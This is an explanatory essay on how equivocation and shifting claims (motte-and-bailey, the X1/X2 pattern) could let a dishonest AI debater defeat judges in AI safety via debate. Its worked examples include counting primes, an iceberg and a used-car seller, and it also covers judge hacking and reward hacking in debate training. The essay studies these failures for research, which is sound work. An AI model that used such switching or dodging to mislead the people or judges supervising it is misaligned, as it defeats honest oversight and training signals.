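# Equivocation and shifting claims as a way persuasive AI could defeat human judges

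## Debate before a judge, and what it means to shift a claim

Equivocation is the use of one expression in two senses within an argument that works only if the sense stays the same. Suppose a man selling a used car tells a buyer, "I've checked it." When the buyer asks what that involved, the seller truthfully says that he looked the car over with the engine running and found nothing wrong, and the buyer accepts this. A few minutes later, the seller says that since he has checked the car, there is no point in paying a mechanic to inspect it. In his earlier answer, "checked" meant looking the car over, but his advice follows only if it means something close to a mechanic's inspection.

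The seller's claim can be read in two ways. The weak reading is defensible but does not support his conclusion, while the strong reading would support it but is false. He defended the weak reading and drew his conclusion from the strong one. The same move matters in AI safety because some researchers want to supervise AI systems by having them argue in front of a person and training them on that person's verdict. If the person misses the switch, the training rewards the system that made it. Few experiments have isolated equivocation, and most of the evidence concerns persuasion or judging in general, so the extent of the problem in practice is still uncertain.

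### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address the limits of human feedback. People can train a system by demonstrating a task if they can do it themselves, or by rating the system's results if they can recognise a good one. Some tasks allow neither, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to find. In debate, a second AI system tries to find that flaw.

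In the simplest version, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to raise its own chance of winning. Both debaters can be copies of a single model playing against itself, which is how the strongest Go programs learned. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. To save human time, the proposal also allows for a model that predicts human verdicts and judges most debates. In much of the later work, the judge is an AI model weaker than the debaters.

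The worked example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement raises something the judge had not considered, and the exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing everything relevant to the choice. If both debate well, the outcome is evidence about all the lines they left out.

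Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. If the claim holds, they hope that two well-trained debaters will both settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can, since any lie would let the opponent win.

Counting primes shows the claim at its strongest. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some large number, and her figure is wrong. She must also state how many fall in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half by subtraction. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice has to split that half in the same way, Bob picks a wrong quarter, and they continue until a single number is left, which takes twenty steps for a range of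 about a million. The judge only has to add and subtract until then, and Alice loses when the judge tests whether the last number is prime and finds that her answer for it is wrong.

Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. With perfect play, a judge of modest computing power can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge can check answers only to problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. They offer this only as an analogy for human debate. The prime example shows one reason for caution. Alice cannot sustain her lie because "prime" and every figure she states keep the same meaning throughout.

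The proposal covers misleading behaviour as well as outright falsehoods. It suggests telling judges to punish such behaviour once the other debater has revealed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. It also calls for a single exposed flaw to be enough to lose, whereas competitive debating would weigh it against the speaker's other points. In principle this covers the car seller, whose statement was misleading. But the instruction only takes effect after the opponent has convinced the judge that the claim shifted. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

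### Consultancy and judge hacking

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues without an opponent. The judge has not read the story that the expert has read, and must choose between two answers to a question about it. The expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time. The judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. The expert gets twice the space of a single debater, so that a round of consultancy contains as much argument as a round of debate.

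Consultancy represents a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true answers from answers that only sound true, RLHF trains the model to sound true. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case because a real model trained this way may well be right more than half the time and need not intend to deceive anyone. The car buyer is in a consultancy. He can ask what "checked" means, but nobody else present has a reason to ask for him or to notice that the answer no longer fits what the seller says next. In a debate, the seller's opponent would have a reason to do both.

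Adding an opponent does not remove the judge's own weaknesses, and a debater can discover them through training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, observe that people lean on prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, which advanced AI systems may learn to exploit. They call this failure judge hacking, a term from earlier work by Voudouris and colleagues. A debater hacks the judge when it wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. The errors have to be systematic because random ones help both sides about equally, while training on a judge who repeats the same error rewards whatever causes it.

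Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran experiments at Google DeepMind in which one debater solved a mathematics problem, a second attacked the solution, and the verdict of a weaker AI judge determined the reward for both. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. An accompanying post of the same title, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, adds that only the solver's first answer matters once training is over. The critic may therefore lie during the debate, as a zealous defence lawyer might overstate a case, provided that the pressure makes the first answer more accurate. In the 2018 version of debate, by contrast, both debaters choose what to argue and neither has to defend a falsehood. Most experiments with human judges also differ from that version, because they assign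 the correct answer to one side, the honest debater, and a wrong answer to the other, the dishonest debater.

Equivocation would be a form of judge hacking if judges regularly missed it, but there is no evidence from these training runs that they do. The tricks the DeepMind researchers describe were long critiques, capital letters and demands for a verdict. Liu and colleagues found that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average, but they did not include equivocation among the fallacies they planted.

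### Three ways to shift a claim

The car seller keeps the same word but changes its meaning, which is equivocation in the strict sense. This leaves little trace in a transcript, because a reader would find "checked" in both places and see no contradiction. To expose the switch, an opponent has to argue that the word must have meant one thing when the judge accepted the claim and must mean something else now.

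A speaker can also retreat to a weaker claim without using any ambiguous word. Suppose the seller had said that the car would give no trouble for years. When the buyer asks about the timing belt, the seller answers that he is only saying that the car runs well today. He then defends his price by arguing that a car with years of trouble-free driving ahead of it is worth what he is asking. He has supported only the weaker claim. Here the opponent can at least quote two different sentences, but still has to show that the claim about today is weaker and that the price depends on the stronger one.

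The philosopher Shackel (2005), in *The vacuity of postmodernist methodology*, coined the term motte-and-bailey for the retreat followed by the return, a habit he found in postmodernist writing. The term comes from a type of medieval castle. The bailey is the pleasant land inside a ditch, where people want to live but which they cannot hold against a serious attack. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dank but very hard to take. The defenders withdraw to the tower under attack and reoccupy the land when the attackers give up. In argument, the bailey is a bold claim and the motte is a safe one. The term applies only if the speaker returns to the bold claim, because a speaker who stays with the safe claim has given up the bold one.

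Equivocation and shifting claims overlap. Shackel counts a single mildly ambiguous statement as the simplest motte-and-bailey, and his example is the remark that anything constructed could be constructed differently. This can mean, trivially, that people form their own beliefs and give words their meanings, or it can suggest that truth itself is arbitrary. A speaker who uses such a sentence can hold both positions at once, without visibly switching between them. But a whole doctrine can also be a motte-and-bailey, with a dull, defensible core surrounded by exciting claims, and in that case no single word needs to have two senses.

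In an open reversal, a speaker changes a claim and everyone knows it. For example, a car seller says that the timing belt is new, then admits that it is the original belt after the buyer produces the service record. The judge can compare the two statements and ask how the change affects the conclusion.

The 2018 rules punish open reversal more plainly than any other change of claim. If Alice had answered Bob's Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues concede that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they care about the end of training, when both debaters should already be using their best arguments. The rule makes sense on that assumption, but it means that a debater whose claim has just failed loses by admitting it and may still win by keeping the same words and quietly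 changing their meaning.

### Why there may be no lie to refute

The central claim compares lying with refuting a lie, which presupposes that there is a lie to refute. It is hard to find one in the car seller's argument. He did check the car, in the sense he gave when asked, and it is reasonable to say that a properly checked car does not need a second inspection. Each statement is defensible on its own, but the fault is the assumption that "checked" means the same thing in both. An opponent who looks for a false sentence, as Bob does with Alice's prime counts, may not find one.

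Narrowing the dispute, debate's great strength elsewhere, may not help either. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player claims that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass, then has to explain why there is no green above or below it, and the dispute narrows until a single pixel settles it. In informal play, they found lying extremely difficult. A dispute about what someone meant by a word does not narrow to a single point in this way, because the judge has to compare two passages.

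"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which gives some idea of how much a liar can gain by shifting its claim, though it involves no language. The judge was a neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few revealed pixels. Shown six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one against it. When the liar had to name its false digit before play began, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. When the liar could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit, the honest player won 74.4%. With four pixels the drop was larger, from 85.2% to 59.7%.

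The second version in effect lets the liar name its digit after the last pixel, so the gap between the versions measures how much the liar gains by not committing early. Irving and colleagues call early commitment crucial. A debater who equivocates can similarly wait until it is challenged to settle what its claim meant. The comparison is suggestive but limited, because the judge in that experiment was a fixed classifier, while a human judge can ask what a word means and remember the answer.

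Experimenters who work with language have run into this problem and written rules against it. Carro and colleagues required each debater to hold to one consistent line of argument, partly to stop it from exploiting linguistic ambiguity. They worried that models trained to be truthful, when assigned a false statement, would drift towards the opponent's position and express the same content in different words. One of their topics was whether humans have developed operational quantum computers. A debater on the false side could take "operational" to mean "commercially useful", agree with its opponent on every fact, and still appear to disagree. The rule was sensible for a study of whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs, but it means that their results come from debates in which the instructions discouraged shifting claims.

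## How an ambiguous claim survives every challenge

A critic of the car seller's argument has to attack it at some particular point, and the seller can wait to see which point before he settles what "checked" meant. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on debates that they ran with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019, reduce this manoeuvre to a three-line argument:

1. X is true.
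2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore Y.

The dishonest debater wants the judge to accept Y, a wrong answer, and argues for it using X, a claim with two reasonable readings. The weak reading, X1, is true but does not imply Y. The strong reading, X2, implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes X, the dishonest debater replies that it meant X1. If the honest debater disputes that X implies Y, the dishonest debater replies that it meant X2. For the car seller, X is "I've checked the car" and Y is "you don't need a mechanic". X1 means a quick look, and X2 means a mechanic's inspection.

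On either reading, one of the first two lines is false. The same is true of any argument of this form that ends in a wrong answer, because if X were true and implied Y, then Y would be true. So the honest debater always has a false line to attack once the meaning of X is fixed. But each line is true on one of the readings, and a dishonest debater who waits for the attack before choosing a reading can defend whichever line is challenged.

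Debate is vulnerable to this because it narrows disputes. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues tried, each debater supports its answer with a few short claims, and the opponent objects to some of them. The next round covers only one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. A dishonest debater who wins on "X is true" therefore never has to defend "X implies Y". In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described a version in which the judge sees even less: one question, its two answers, and the sub-questions and answers each debater offers in support. A judge who sees X in only one such context may find the debater's reading of it natural and never learn that the argument needed a different reading elsewhere.

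Barnes and colleagues call the move very similar to a motte-and-bailey. One difference is that someone defending a motte-and-bailey always retreats to the weak claim, whereas a debater using the X1/X2 pattern does so only if the opponent denies X. If the opponent grants X but denies that Y follows, the strong reading is the safe one, because X2 does imply Y and nobody is asking whether X2 is true.

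### Counting a prime twice

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a dispute over how many primes there are up to 20. The honest debater correctly says eight, and the dishonest debater says nine. They first narrow the dispute to the numbers up to 10, where the honest debater counts four primes and the dishonest debater counts five. They then narrow it to the numbers between 5 and 10, where the honest debater counts one and the dishonest debater counts two. To reach five primes up to 10, the dishonest debater also needs three between 0 and 5.

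The four primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The dishonest debater counts three primes between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each count looks right on its own, but the total comes to five only because both counts include 5.

Whether a given step is wrong depends on whether "between" includes the numbers at the ends of the range. There are four possibilities if the word keeps one meaning throughout:

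| "Between" includes | "Three primes between 0 and 5" | "Two primes between 5 and 10" | "Adding the counts gives the total" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | False, because 5 counts twice |
| The upper end only | True (2, 3, 5) | False (7 only) | True |
| The lower end only | False (2, 3) | True (5, 7) | True |
| Neither end | False (2, 3) | False (7 only) | False, because 5 counts nowhere |

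(If "between" includes the lower end only, the number 10 drops out of the count, but 10 is not prime.)

No row is true in every column, so the argument fails on every consistent reading, but every column is true in at least one row. If the honest debater disputes either count, the dishonest debater says both ends belong to the range and lists the primes. If the honest debater disputes the addition, the dishonest debater says each range includes only its upper end, so no number counts twice. In the schema, X is the pair of counts and Y is the total of five. Including both ends gives X1, which is true but does not yield the total, while including only the upper end gives X2, which would yield the total but is false.

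The prime-counting debate in the 2018 proposal avoids this weakness through its notation. Irving and colleagues write the two halves of the range as [0, x/2) and [x/2, x), where a square bracket includes the end point and a round one excludes it. Every number in the range therefore belongs to exactly one half, so Alice cannot count a prime twice or say later that she meant something else by the range. If the debate were in ordinary English, with "between" in place of the brackets, she could change what she meant after being challenged.

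### Who moves first

The dishonest debater's advantage comes from timing. A small table can isolate this advantage by representing the debate as a game in which the dishonest debater chooses a reading of the claim and the honest debater chooses a step to attack.

| | Honest debater attacks "X is true" | Honest debater attacks "X implies Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest debater means X1 (weak reading) | Dishonest debater wins | Honest debater wins |
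| Dishonest debater means X2 (strong reading) | Honest debater wins | Dishonest debater wins |

*Author's illustration. It assumes that the honest debater can attack only one step, and that the judge rules on that step alone and without error, taking X in the sense that the dishonest debater gives it.*

If the dishonest debater chooses its reading of the claim after the attack, the honest debater never wins. Whichever attack (column) the honest debater chooses, the dishonest debater picks a reading (row) that beats it.

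Now suppose the dishonest debater has to fix its reading beforehand but can keep it secret. An honest debater who tosses a coin to pick which step to attack will win half the time, whichever reading its opponent has fixed. It cannot count on doing better, because the dishonest debater can also pick its reading by tossing a coin. If the honest debater learns the reading before it attacks, it always wins.

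The wording of the argument and the skill of the judge are the same in all of these cases. The table already assumes that judges make no mistakes on single steps, so training them to rule more accurately on those steps would not help the honest debater here. The liar in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits gained in the same way by naming its digit late.

Having the dishonest debater secretly commit to one reading is a weak protection, because on a question with two possible answers, an honest debater who wins half the time does no better than a judge who guesses. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing draws as about it winning, because a method is unusable if its debates usually end in draws. Longer arguments lower the honest debater's odds further. The prime argument has three steps, and the dishonest debater can choose among three readings,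 each of which makes a different step fail. If it picks one at random and keeps it secret, an honest debater who can attack only one step wins a third of the time.

These figures describe an idealised game and do not predict how often people fall for equivocation. Under the rules in *Writeup*, the judge could look back at earlier rounds for context, and the honest debater could try to point out that the meaning of X had changed. Both help the honest side, but real judges also make mistakes about single steps.

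### What an iceberg displaces

One example arose in the physics debates without anyone designing it as a trap. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water, and the question is what happens to the water level. One debater wrongly concluded that the tub would overflow, arguing that the iceberg would sink lower once its air escaped and so displace more water.

To see why, suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms and the air trapped in it weighs almost nothing. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces about 900 litres as long as it floats. At first, the part below the waterline might be 800 litres of ice and 100 litres of trapped air. When the air escapes and water fills the cavity, the ice has to displace the 900 litres by itself, so the iceberg sinks until 900 litres of ice are under water. There are now 100 more litres of ice below the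 waterline, but the iceberg still displaces 900 litres, so the water level in the tub does not change.

"The displacement of the iceberg increases" is therefore true if "the iceberg" means the ice that remains after the air has gone, but false if it means the whole object, air included. The tub would overflow only if the whole object displaced more water. If the opponent denied that the displacement increases, the debater could point to the extra ice under water. If the opponent denied that the tub would overflow, the debater could speak as though the whole object were displacing more water. Barnes and colleagues describe this as equivocation over "the iceberg", with the debater ready to use whichever definition suited the challenge.

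The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" can also mean either the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, which is larger when some of the air is also below the waterline. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the downward force the iceberg actually exerts, which is slightly less because the surrounding air helps hold it up. The iceberg also displaces air as well as water. Barnes and colleagues point out that any of these choices could decide whether a statement about displacement is correct. The debaters used ordinary vocabulary, and a reader with school physics would probably not have noticed that "displacement" needed a definition.

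This is good evidence that the X1/X2 pattern can arise in a real dispute between people who know the subject. But it is a single example, and it does not measure how often judges miss the switch.

### Why asking for a definition may not be enough

An honest debater that suspects a switch can ask which reading its opponent means. Barnes and colleagues accept that this should work if X1 and X2 are the only readings. Once the opponent answers, the honest debater knows which step to attack, and the game becomes the one it always wins.

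The iceberg example shows how asking for definitions can fail. Suppose the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and the dishonest debater says it does not. "Displacement" could still mean either the volume of ice under water or the water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. If the dishonest debater answers in terms of weight, then "weight" needs a definition too. Four independent choices with two options each would give sixteen readings, and separating them all would take four questions. Each answer takes up space in the transcript, and the argument will contain other terms to define. If the space runs out while two relevant readings of X remain, the dishonest debater can still switch between them.

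Dishonest debaters can also avoid a question by pretending not to understand it or complaining that it is too vague to answer, as some did in the early free-form debates at OpenAI. A judge who does not know the subject may struggle to distinguish this from an honest request for clarification, since some questions really are too vague.

The honest debater can instead attack one step, wait for the answer, and then show that this answer ruins the other step. In the iceberg debate, it would have to remind the judge that the argument for overflow depended on an increase in the total water displaced, and point out that the opponent was now defending only an increase in the water displaced by the ice. Barnes and colleagues offer a sentence that does this, but it takes more than 200 characters, and their rules at the time allowed 250 per round for an argument and another 250 for objections. They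 report that such explanations might work sometimes but did not seem to work reliably. Displacement is a fairly easy idea, and they expected the problem to get much worse with concepts unfamiliar to the judge.

Barnes first thought of making debaters list every claim they would want to use, then letting them refer only to claims on that list. She told Filan that she gave this up as unworkable. A debate can branch in so many directions that nobody can write down in advance everything they would need to say, especially when an opponent is looking for a question the list does not cover. Her team settled on cross-examination instead, in which a copy of the debater that has not seen the later challenge says what the claim meant.

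A rule that ambiguous claims lose would also penalize honest debaters. They have the same space limits as dishonest debaters and must explain the same unfamiliar concepts to the same judge, so they make ambiguous claims too. Debate adds to the ambiguity because it breaks an argument into pieces small enough for the judge to assess, and each piece loses some of its meaning out of context.

In the primes example, too, an honest debater might say that there are two primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, which makes four. That is correct if "between" includes the lower end and excludes the upper one. But the word is as ambiguous here as in the dishonest argument, and an opponent could object that 5 is between 0 and 5, which would make the first count three. A judge who punished ambiguity would have to punish both debaters. Only the honest argument has a reading on which every step holds.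 To see this, the judge has to apply a single reading throughout the argument, which is much more work than noticing that a word is ambiguous.

Even a very careful reader might not be able to sort out the accusations. Barnes gave Filan the example of someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem he does not understand at all. Each physicist claims to have found a flaw in the other's argument, and the listener cannot tell which alleged flaw to look into. He would have the same trouble if each accused the other of changing what a term meant.

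### When an exact description is too long to read

Barnes and colleagues also state the problem formally, which connects it to the theorem about PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve given unlimited time, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. The memory may grow as the square or the cube of that length, for example, but it may not double with every added symbol.

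A long process may need very little memory. A six-digit odometer can show a million different numbers before it repeats one, but each reading is only six digits long. A computer with n bits of memory can likewise pass through 2ⁿ different states, though each state takes only n bits to describe completely. PSPACE therefore includes problems that would take far too much time to work through, provided each intermediate state is short enough to write down.

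A debate can check such a process because each state is short. Irving and colleagues apply the halving method from the prime-counting debate to the steps of the process, until Alice and Bob disagree about a single step. Alice writes out the full state at each midpoint, so it is always clear what she has claimed.

Barnes and colleagues then take a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and whose state is longer than the entire debate transcript. The dishonest debater claims that the machine is in state A at the beginning, B halfway through and C at the end, but C is wrong. Because the debater can no longer write these states out in full, it has to describe them. Suppose a state has 1,000 bits and the debater has room for a 100-bit description. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states and only 2¹⁰⁰ possible descriptions, so on average each description fits 2⁹⁰⁰ states.

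Suppose a machine stores a three-digit number and adds 150 to it in each half of its run, but the debaters have room to mention only the first digit. The dishonest debater says that the number starts in the 200s, reaches the 400s halfway and ends in the 600s. This is impossible, because adding 300 to a number in the 200s gives a number in the 500s. If the honest debater attacks the first half, the dishonest debater can say that the number went from 260 to 410. If the honest debater attacks the second half, it can say that the number went from 460 to 610. Like the car seller's "checked", "in the 400s" can be given a different meaning in answer to each challenge. The first half requires a midpoint from 400 to 449 and the second requires one from 450 to 499, so no midpoint fits both.

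With numbers this small, the honest debater can ask whether the midpoint was below 450 and then attack the half that the answer rules out. Barnes and colleagues think one question is also enough in the first round of the large computation. Only one midpoint follows from the starting state and only one leads to the claimed final state, so the honest debater can ask about a bit on which the two differ. After another round or so, however, the disputed stretch may begin and end with states that the dishonest debater has described only loosely. In that case, a vast number of midpoints fit some version of the beginning and a vast number fit some version of the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater then cannot find out which half contains the error with only polynomially many questions.

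Choosing better questions within an ordinary debate would not remove the limit. A computer could work out who wins a debate game by trying every possible sequence of moves, one at a time, and erasing each before starting the next. This might take an enormous amount of time, but it would never need much more memory than one transcript takes up, and a transcript can be no longer than the judge can read. Any question that such a debate can settle is therefore in PSPACE.

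The theorem is only an analogy for human debate, so it does not prove that people lose track of words like "displacement". Barnes and colleagues suggest, more loosely, that ambiguity is one form the theoretical limit takes in practice. The iceberg example is far from that limit, because a patient judge with enough space could separate its few readings. A concept comes closer to the limit when explaining it takes more text than the judge is willing to read.

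Recent theory suggests that when claims are exact, the amount of checking is not the main obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that debate can decide essentially everything in PSPACE while the judge reads a number of bits of the transcript that grows only logarithmically with the length of the question. In one of their constructions, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, and Bob either accepts the computation or points to one gate he says is wrong. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

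This works because Alice has to write down all of her values before Bob chooses where to attack, so Bob is like an honest debater who knows the reading before making a challenge. Alice also can't decide what her values mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transcript in their model could be any string of bits, and that only the judge's procedure gives it structure. Both debaters know that procedure before they begin. The judge of the iceberg debate had no comparable procedure for determining what "displacement" meant.

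## When changing a claim is a fallacy and when it is honest revision

A judge who penalised every change of claim would punish debaters for correcting their mistakes. People often claim more than they can support, and they should claim less when someone objects. The car seller also retreats to a weaker claim when the buyer questions him, so the retreat cannot be what makes his argument dishonest.

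### The right to draw a distinction

Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations*, a treatise on deceptive arguments, discusses contests in which a questioner uses yes-or-no questions to try to make an answerer contradict himself. One of his examples is the argument that evils are good, because what needs to be is good, and evils need to be. "Needs to be" means "ought to exist" in the first premise and "is inevitable" in the second, but an answerer who has said yes to both seems to have accepted the conclusion.

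Aristotle's remedy is to treat an ambiguous question as several questions. He compares it to asking whether Callias and Themistocles are musical, supposing the two men had the same name. A single yes or no would be the wrong kind of reply, even if the same answer were true of both. The answerer should say that the claim is true in one sense and not in another.

An answerer who misses the ambiguity may still correct his answer after the questioner has drawn the conclusion. Aristotle observes that traps are hard to foresee under questioning and easier to see at leisure, so a late correction doesn't prove bad faith. But it leaves the outcome unclear, because anyone who has lost an argument can say afterwards that his opponent refuted only an ambiguous expression. Aristotle therefore urges people to distinguish the meanings early. He adds that many see the ambiguity but keep quiet to avoid looking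 obstructive.

The same treatise contains advice on how to abuse this right. Aristotle says that where opinion on a subject is divided, it is very easy to change one's terminology without anyone noticing, and that the change makes the position irrefutable. An honest answerer and a sophist may therefore make the same change at the same point in the argument.

### What the equivocator still owes

*The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998), a conference paper in argumentation theory, examines an argument that could fool someone. Its premises are that acts prescribed by law are obligatory and that we should disapprove when someone fails to do what is obligatory. Its conclusion is that we should disapprove whenever someone fails to do what the law prescribes. The first premise is plausible if "obligatory" means legally required, and the second if it means morally required.

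The paper adopts the fallacy scholar Douglas Walton's account, on which an equivocator seems to give one good argument but actually gives several defective ones. If "obligatory" keeps the same sense throughout, the opponent has no reason to accept one of the premises, and if its sense changes, the conclusion does not follow. The X1/X2 pattern has the same structure.

Some ambiguities mislead people far more easily than others. Nobody would go to the river to fetch money on the grounds that the money is in the bank and the bank is by the river. The two meanings of "bank" have so little in common that a sentence using both at once sounds like a pun. But "Waiting at a red light is obligatory, and so is helping someone in need" sounds normal, because "obligatory" also has a general sense that covers both duties. According to the conference paper, realistic equivocations depend on words like "obligatory",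 whose meanings are similar enough to confuse. The car seller's "checked" is another such word, since a quick look and a mechanic's inspection are both checks.

An opponent who has already accepted both premises can answer with the traditional *distinguo* ("I distinguish"). She now accepts the first premise only in the legal sense and the second only in the moral sense, so the conclusion no longer follows from what she accepts. If she also wants to accuse the speaker of equivocation, she has to explain how the argument was seriously misleading or which rule of discussion it broke.

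The speaker can still defend his argument. He can argue that people are morally obliged to obey the law, which would make the first premise true in the moral sense as well. Or he can say that he meant "obligatory" in the general sense from the start, and defend the claim that breaking any obligation, legal or moral, deserves disapproval. Either way, he has to support a premise that his opponent has not accepted. The car seller could likewise argue that, for a car of this age, a look with the engine running reveals as much as a mechanic would find. The buyer might not believe him, but would have an argument to assess. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* concludes that a critic should look for a reasonable defence of this kind before alleging a fallacy.

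Loose wording can also be a step towards a precise position. *Ambiguity and Fallacies* (Walton, 1996) discusses the view that ambiguity may serve the goals of a dialogue, for example by helping a politician move towards a fuller policy statement.

### Doctrines built for retreat

Shackel was interested in retreats that people make repeatedly to defend the same body of ideas. He calls a mildly ambiguous statement such as "anything constructed could be constructed differently" a Troll's Truism. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a parody of postmodernist writing that denied there is an external world whose properties are independent of human beings. The literary theorist Stanley Fish replied that sociologists of science accept that the world is real, and say only that people construct the vocabularies in which they describe it. Shackel sees Fish's reply as a retreat to the trivial reading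 of a Troll's Truism.

A writer can also prepare a retreat by redefining a word. Shackel calls this Humpty Dumptying, after the Lewis Carroll character who says that words mean whatever he chooses. Shackel's main example is the philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth is already power, but also that "truth" should be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaces "truth" with that definition in Foucault's text, the seemingly radical thesis about truth becomes some mundane observations about social institutions.

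Shackel argues that if Foucault was offering a theory of truth, and not redefining the word, then the theory is false. He relies on a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski, that any theory of truth must imply sentences such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." Suppose that a statement is true if and only if a society's procedures produce it. In Ptolemy's time those procedures produced the statement that the sun revolves around the earth, so the statement was true according to the theory. It then follows from Tarski's condition that the sun revolved around the earth, which is false.

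On Shackel's reading, Foucault's claims are trivial under the new definition and false under the ordinary one, and they seem profound only because readers have both meanings in mind. Shackel counts fourteen references to truth in one short passage, of which eight fit only the new sense, three fit only the ordinary sense, and three fit either. Even a reader who doubts that this is fair to Foucault can use the method, which is to replace the word with its weak meaning wherever it occurs and see what is left of the argument.

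Skilful redefinition gives a word a double meaning, which Shackel calls an equivocating fulcrum. It lets a little rhetorical force have a large effect on an argument, as a lever does with physical force. A writer first uses the word in the new sense, then presents that sense as the deeper content of the old one, and then writes passages that fit both. Later writers can build on the result without repeating the redefinition.

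A fulcrum does not always need a redefinition. Shackel argues that the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard created one with the word "legitimation". To legitimate science can mean to show that it produces knowledge, which is a task for epistemology, or to show that what it produces is worth having, which is a task for moral and political theory. Lyotard treats these as a single task that only a grand story about history and progress could accomplish. He then reports that nobody believes such stories any more, which makes knowledge itself appear to be in crisis. Shackel finds it laughable to think that people need a grand story to know that it is raining.

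Shackel later explained that he calls the motte-and-bailey a doctrine and not a fallacy because a fallacy is a faulty argument, and a body of beliefs is not an argument. An adherent does commit a fallacy by offering the reasons for the safe claims as though they supported the bold ones.

If one adherent of a doctrine makes its bold claims and another defends its safe ones, neither has necessarily argued badly. But Shackel thinks critics may fault both for the doctrine they profess, since the second helps protect the first from criticism.

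### Retreats that shield a theory

Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, found the same habit in pseudoscience. In a chapter based on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman, he describes "deflationary revisions", in which the defenders of a failed claim reinterpret it as a much weaker one. For example, when Christ did not return in 1873–74 as predicted, Jehovah's Witnesses held that he had returned as an invisible spirit.

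Sigmund Freud traced all neuroses to repressed libido, by which he clearly meant sexual desire. Parts of his theory make no sense otherwise, such as the idea that fathers threaten their sons with castration. The neuroses of soldiers after the First World War were hard to explain this way, and for these cases Freud stretched "libido" to include a general kind of self-love. That let him keep saying that libido lay behind every neurosis.

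In Boudry's most detailed case, the speaker returns to the bold claim. Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, calls a biological system irreducibly complex if it stops functioning when any one part is removed. He argues that such a system could not have evolved, because a precursor missing one of the parts would not have functioned. Critics answer that systems often evolve from parts that previously did something else. Behe then falls back on saying that some systems do stop working when they lose a part, which is true and poses no problem for evolution. According to Boudry, he later goes back to using the concept as if it were a problem for evolution.

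Boudry borrows names for the two halves of this cycle from the philosopher André Kukla. In a "switcheroo", a speaker argues for a weak version of a hypothesis and then pretends to have established a strong one. In a "reverse switcheroo", the speaker asserts the strong version, runs into trouble and pretends to have meant the weak one from the start. Kukla says that someone who alternates between the two can maintain an indefensible position forever.

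Boudry accepts the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that every research programme surrounds its core claims with a "protective belt" of additional hypotheses, which scientists adjust when observations go against them. An adjustment is a bad sign if all it does is save the core claim from refutation, as with the claim that Christ had returned invisibly, which nobody could check by looking. By contrast, when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. This let them work out where to point their telescopes, and they found Neptune.

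### When the accusation is unfair

Diagnosing a motte-and-bailey doctrine does not always defeat it, although Shackel calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal". How defensible a claim is depends partly on who is defending it, since one adherent may have good arguments that another has never heard. A bold claim is also not necessarily false. Most philosophical positions have a secure core surrounded by guesses, which is a normal way to explore a subject. Even returning to the bold claim is legitimate if the speaker brings new arguments for it. The fault lies in how a person argues, which a list of the doctrine's beliefs does not reveal.

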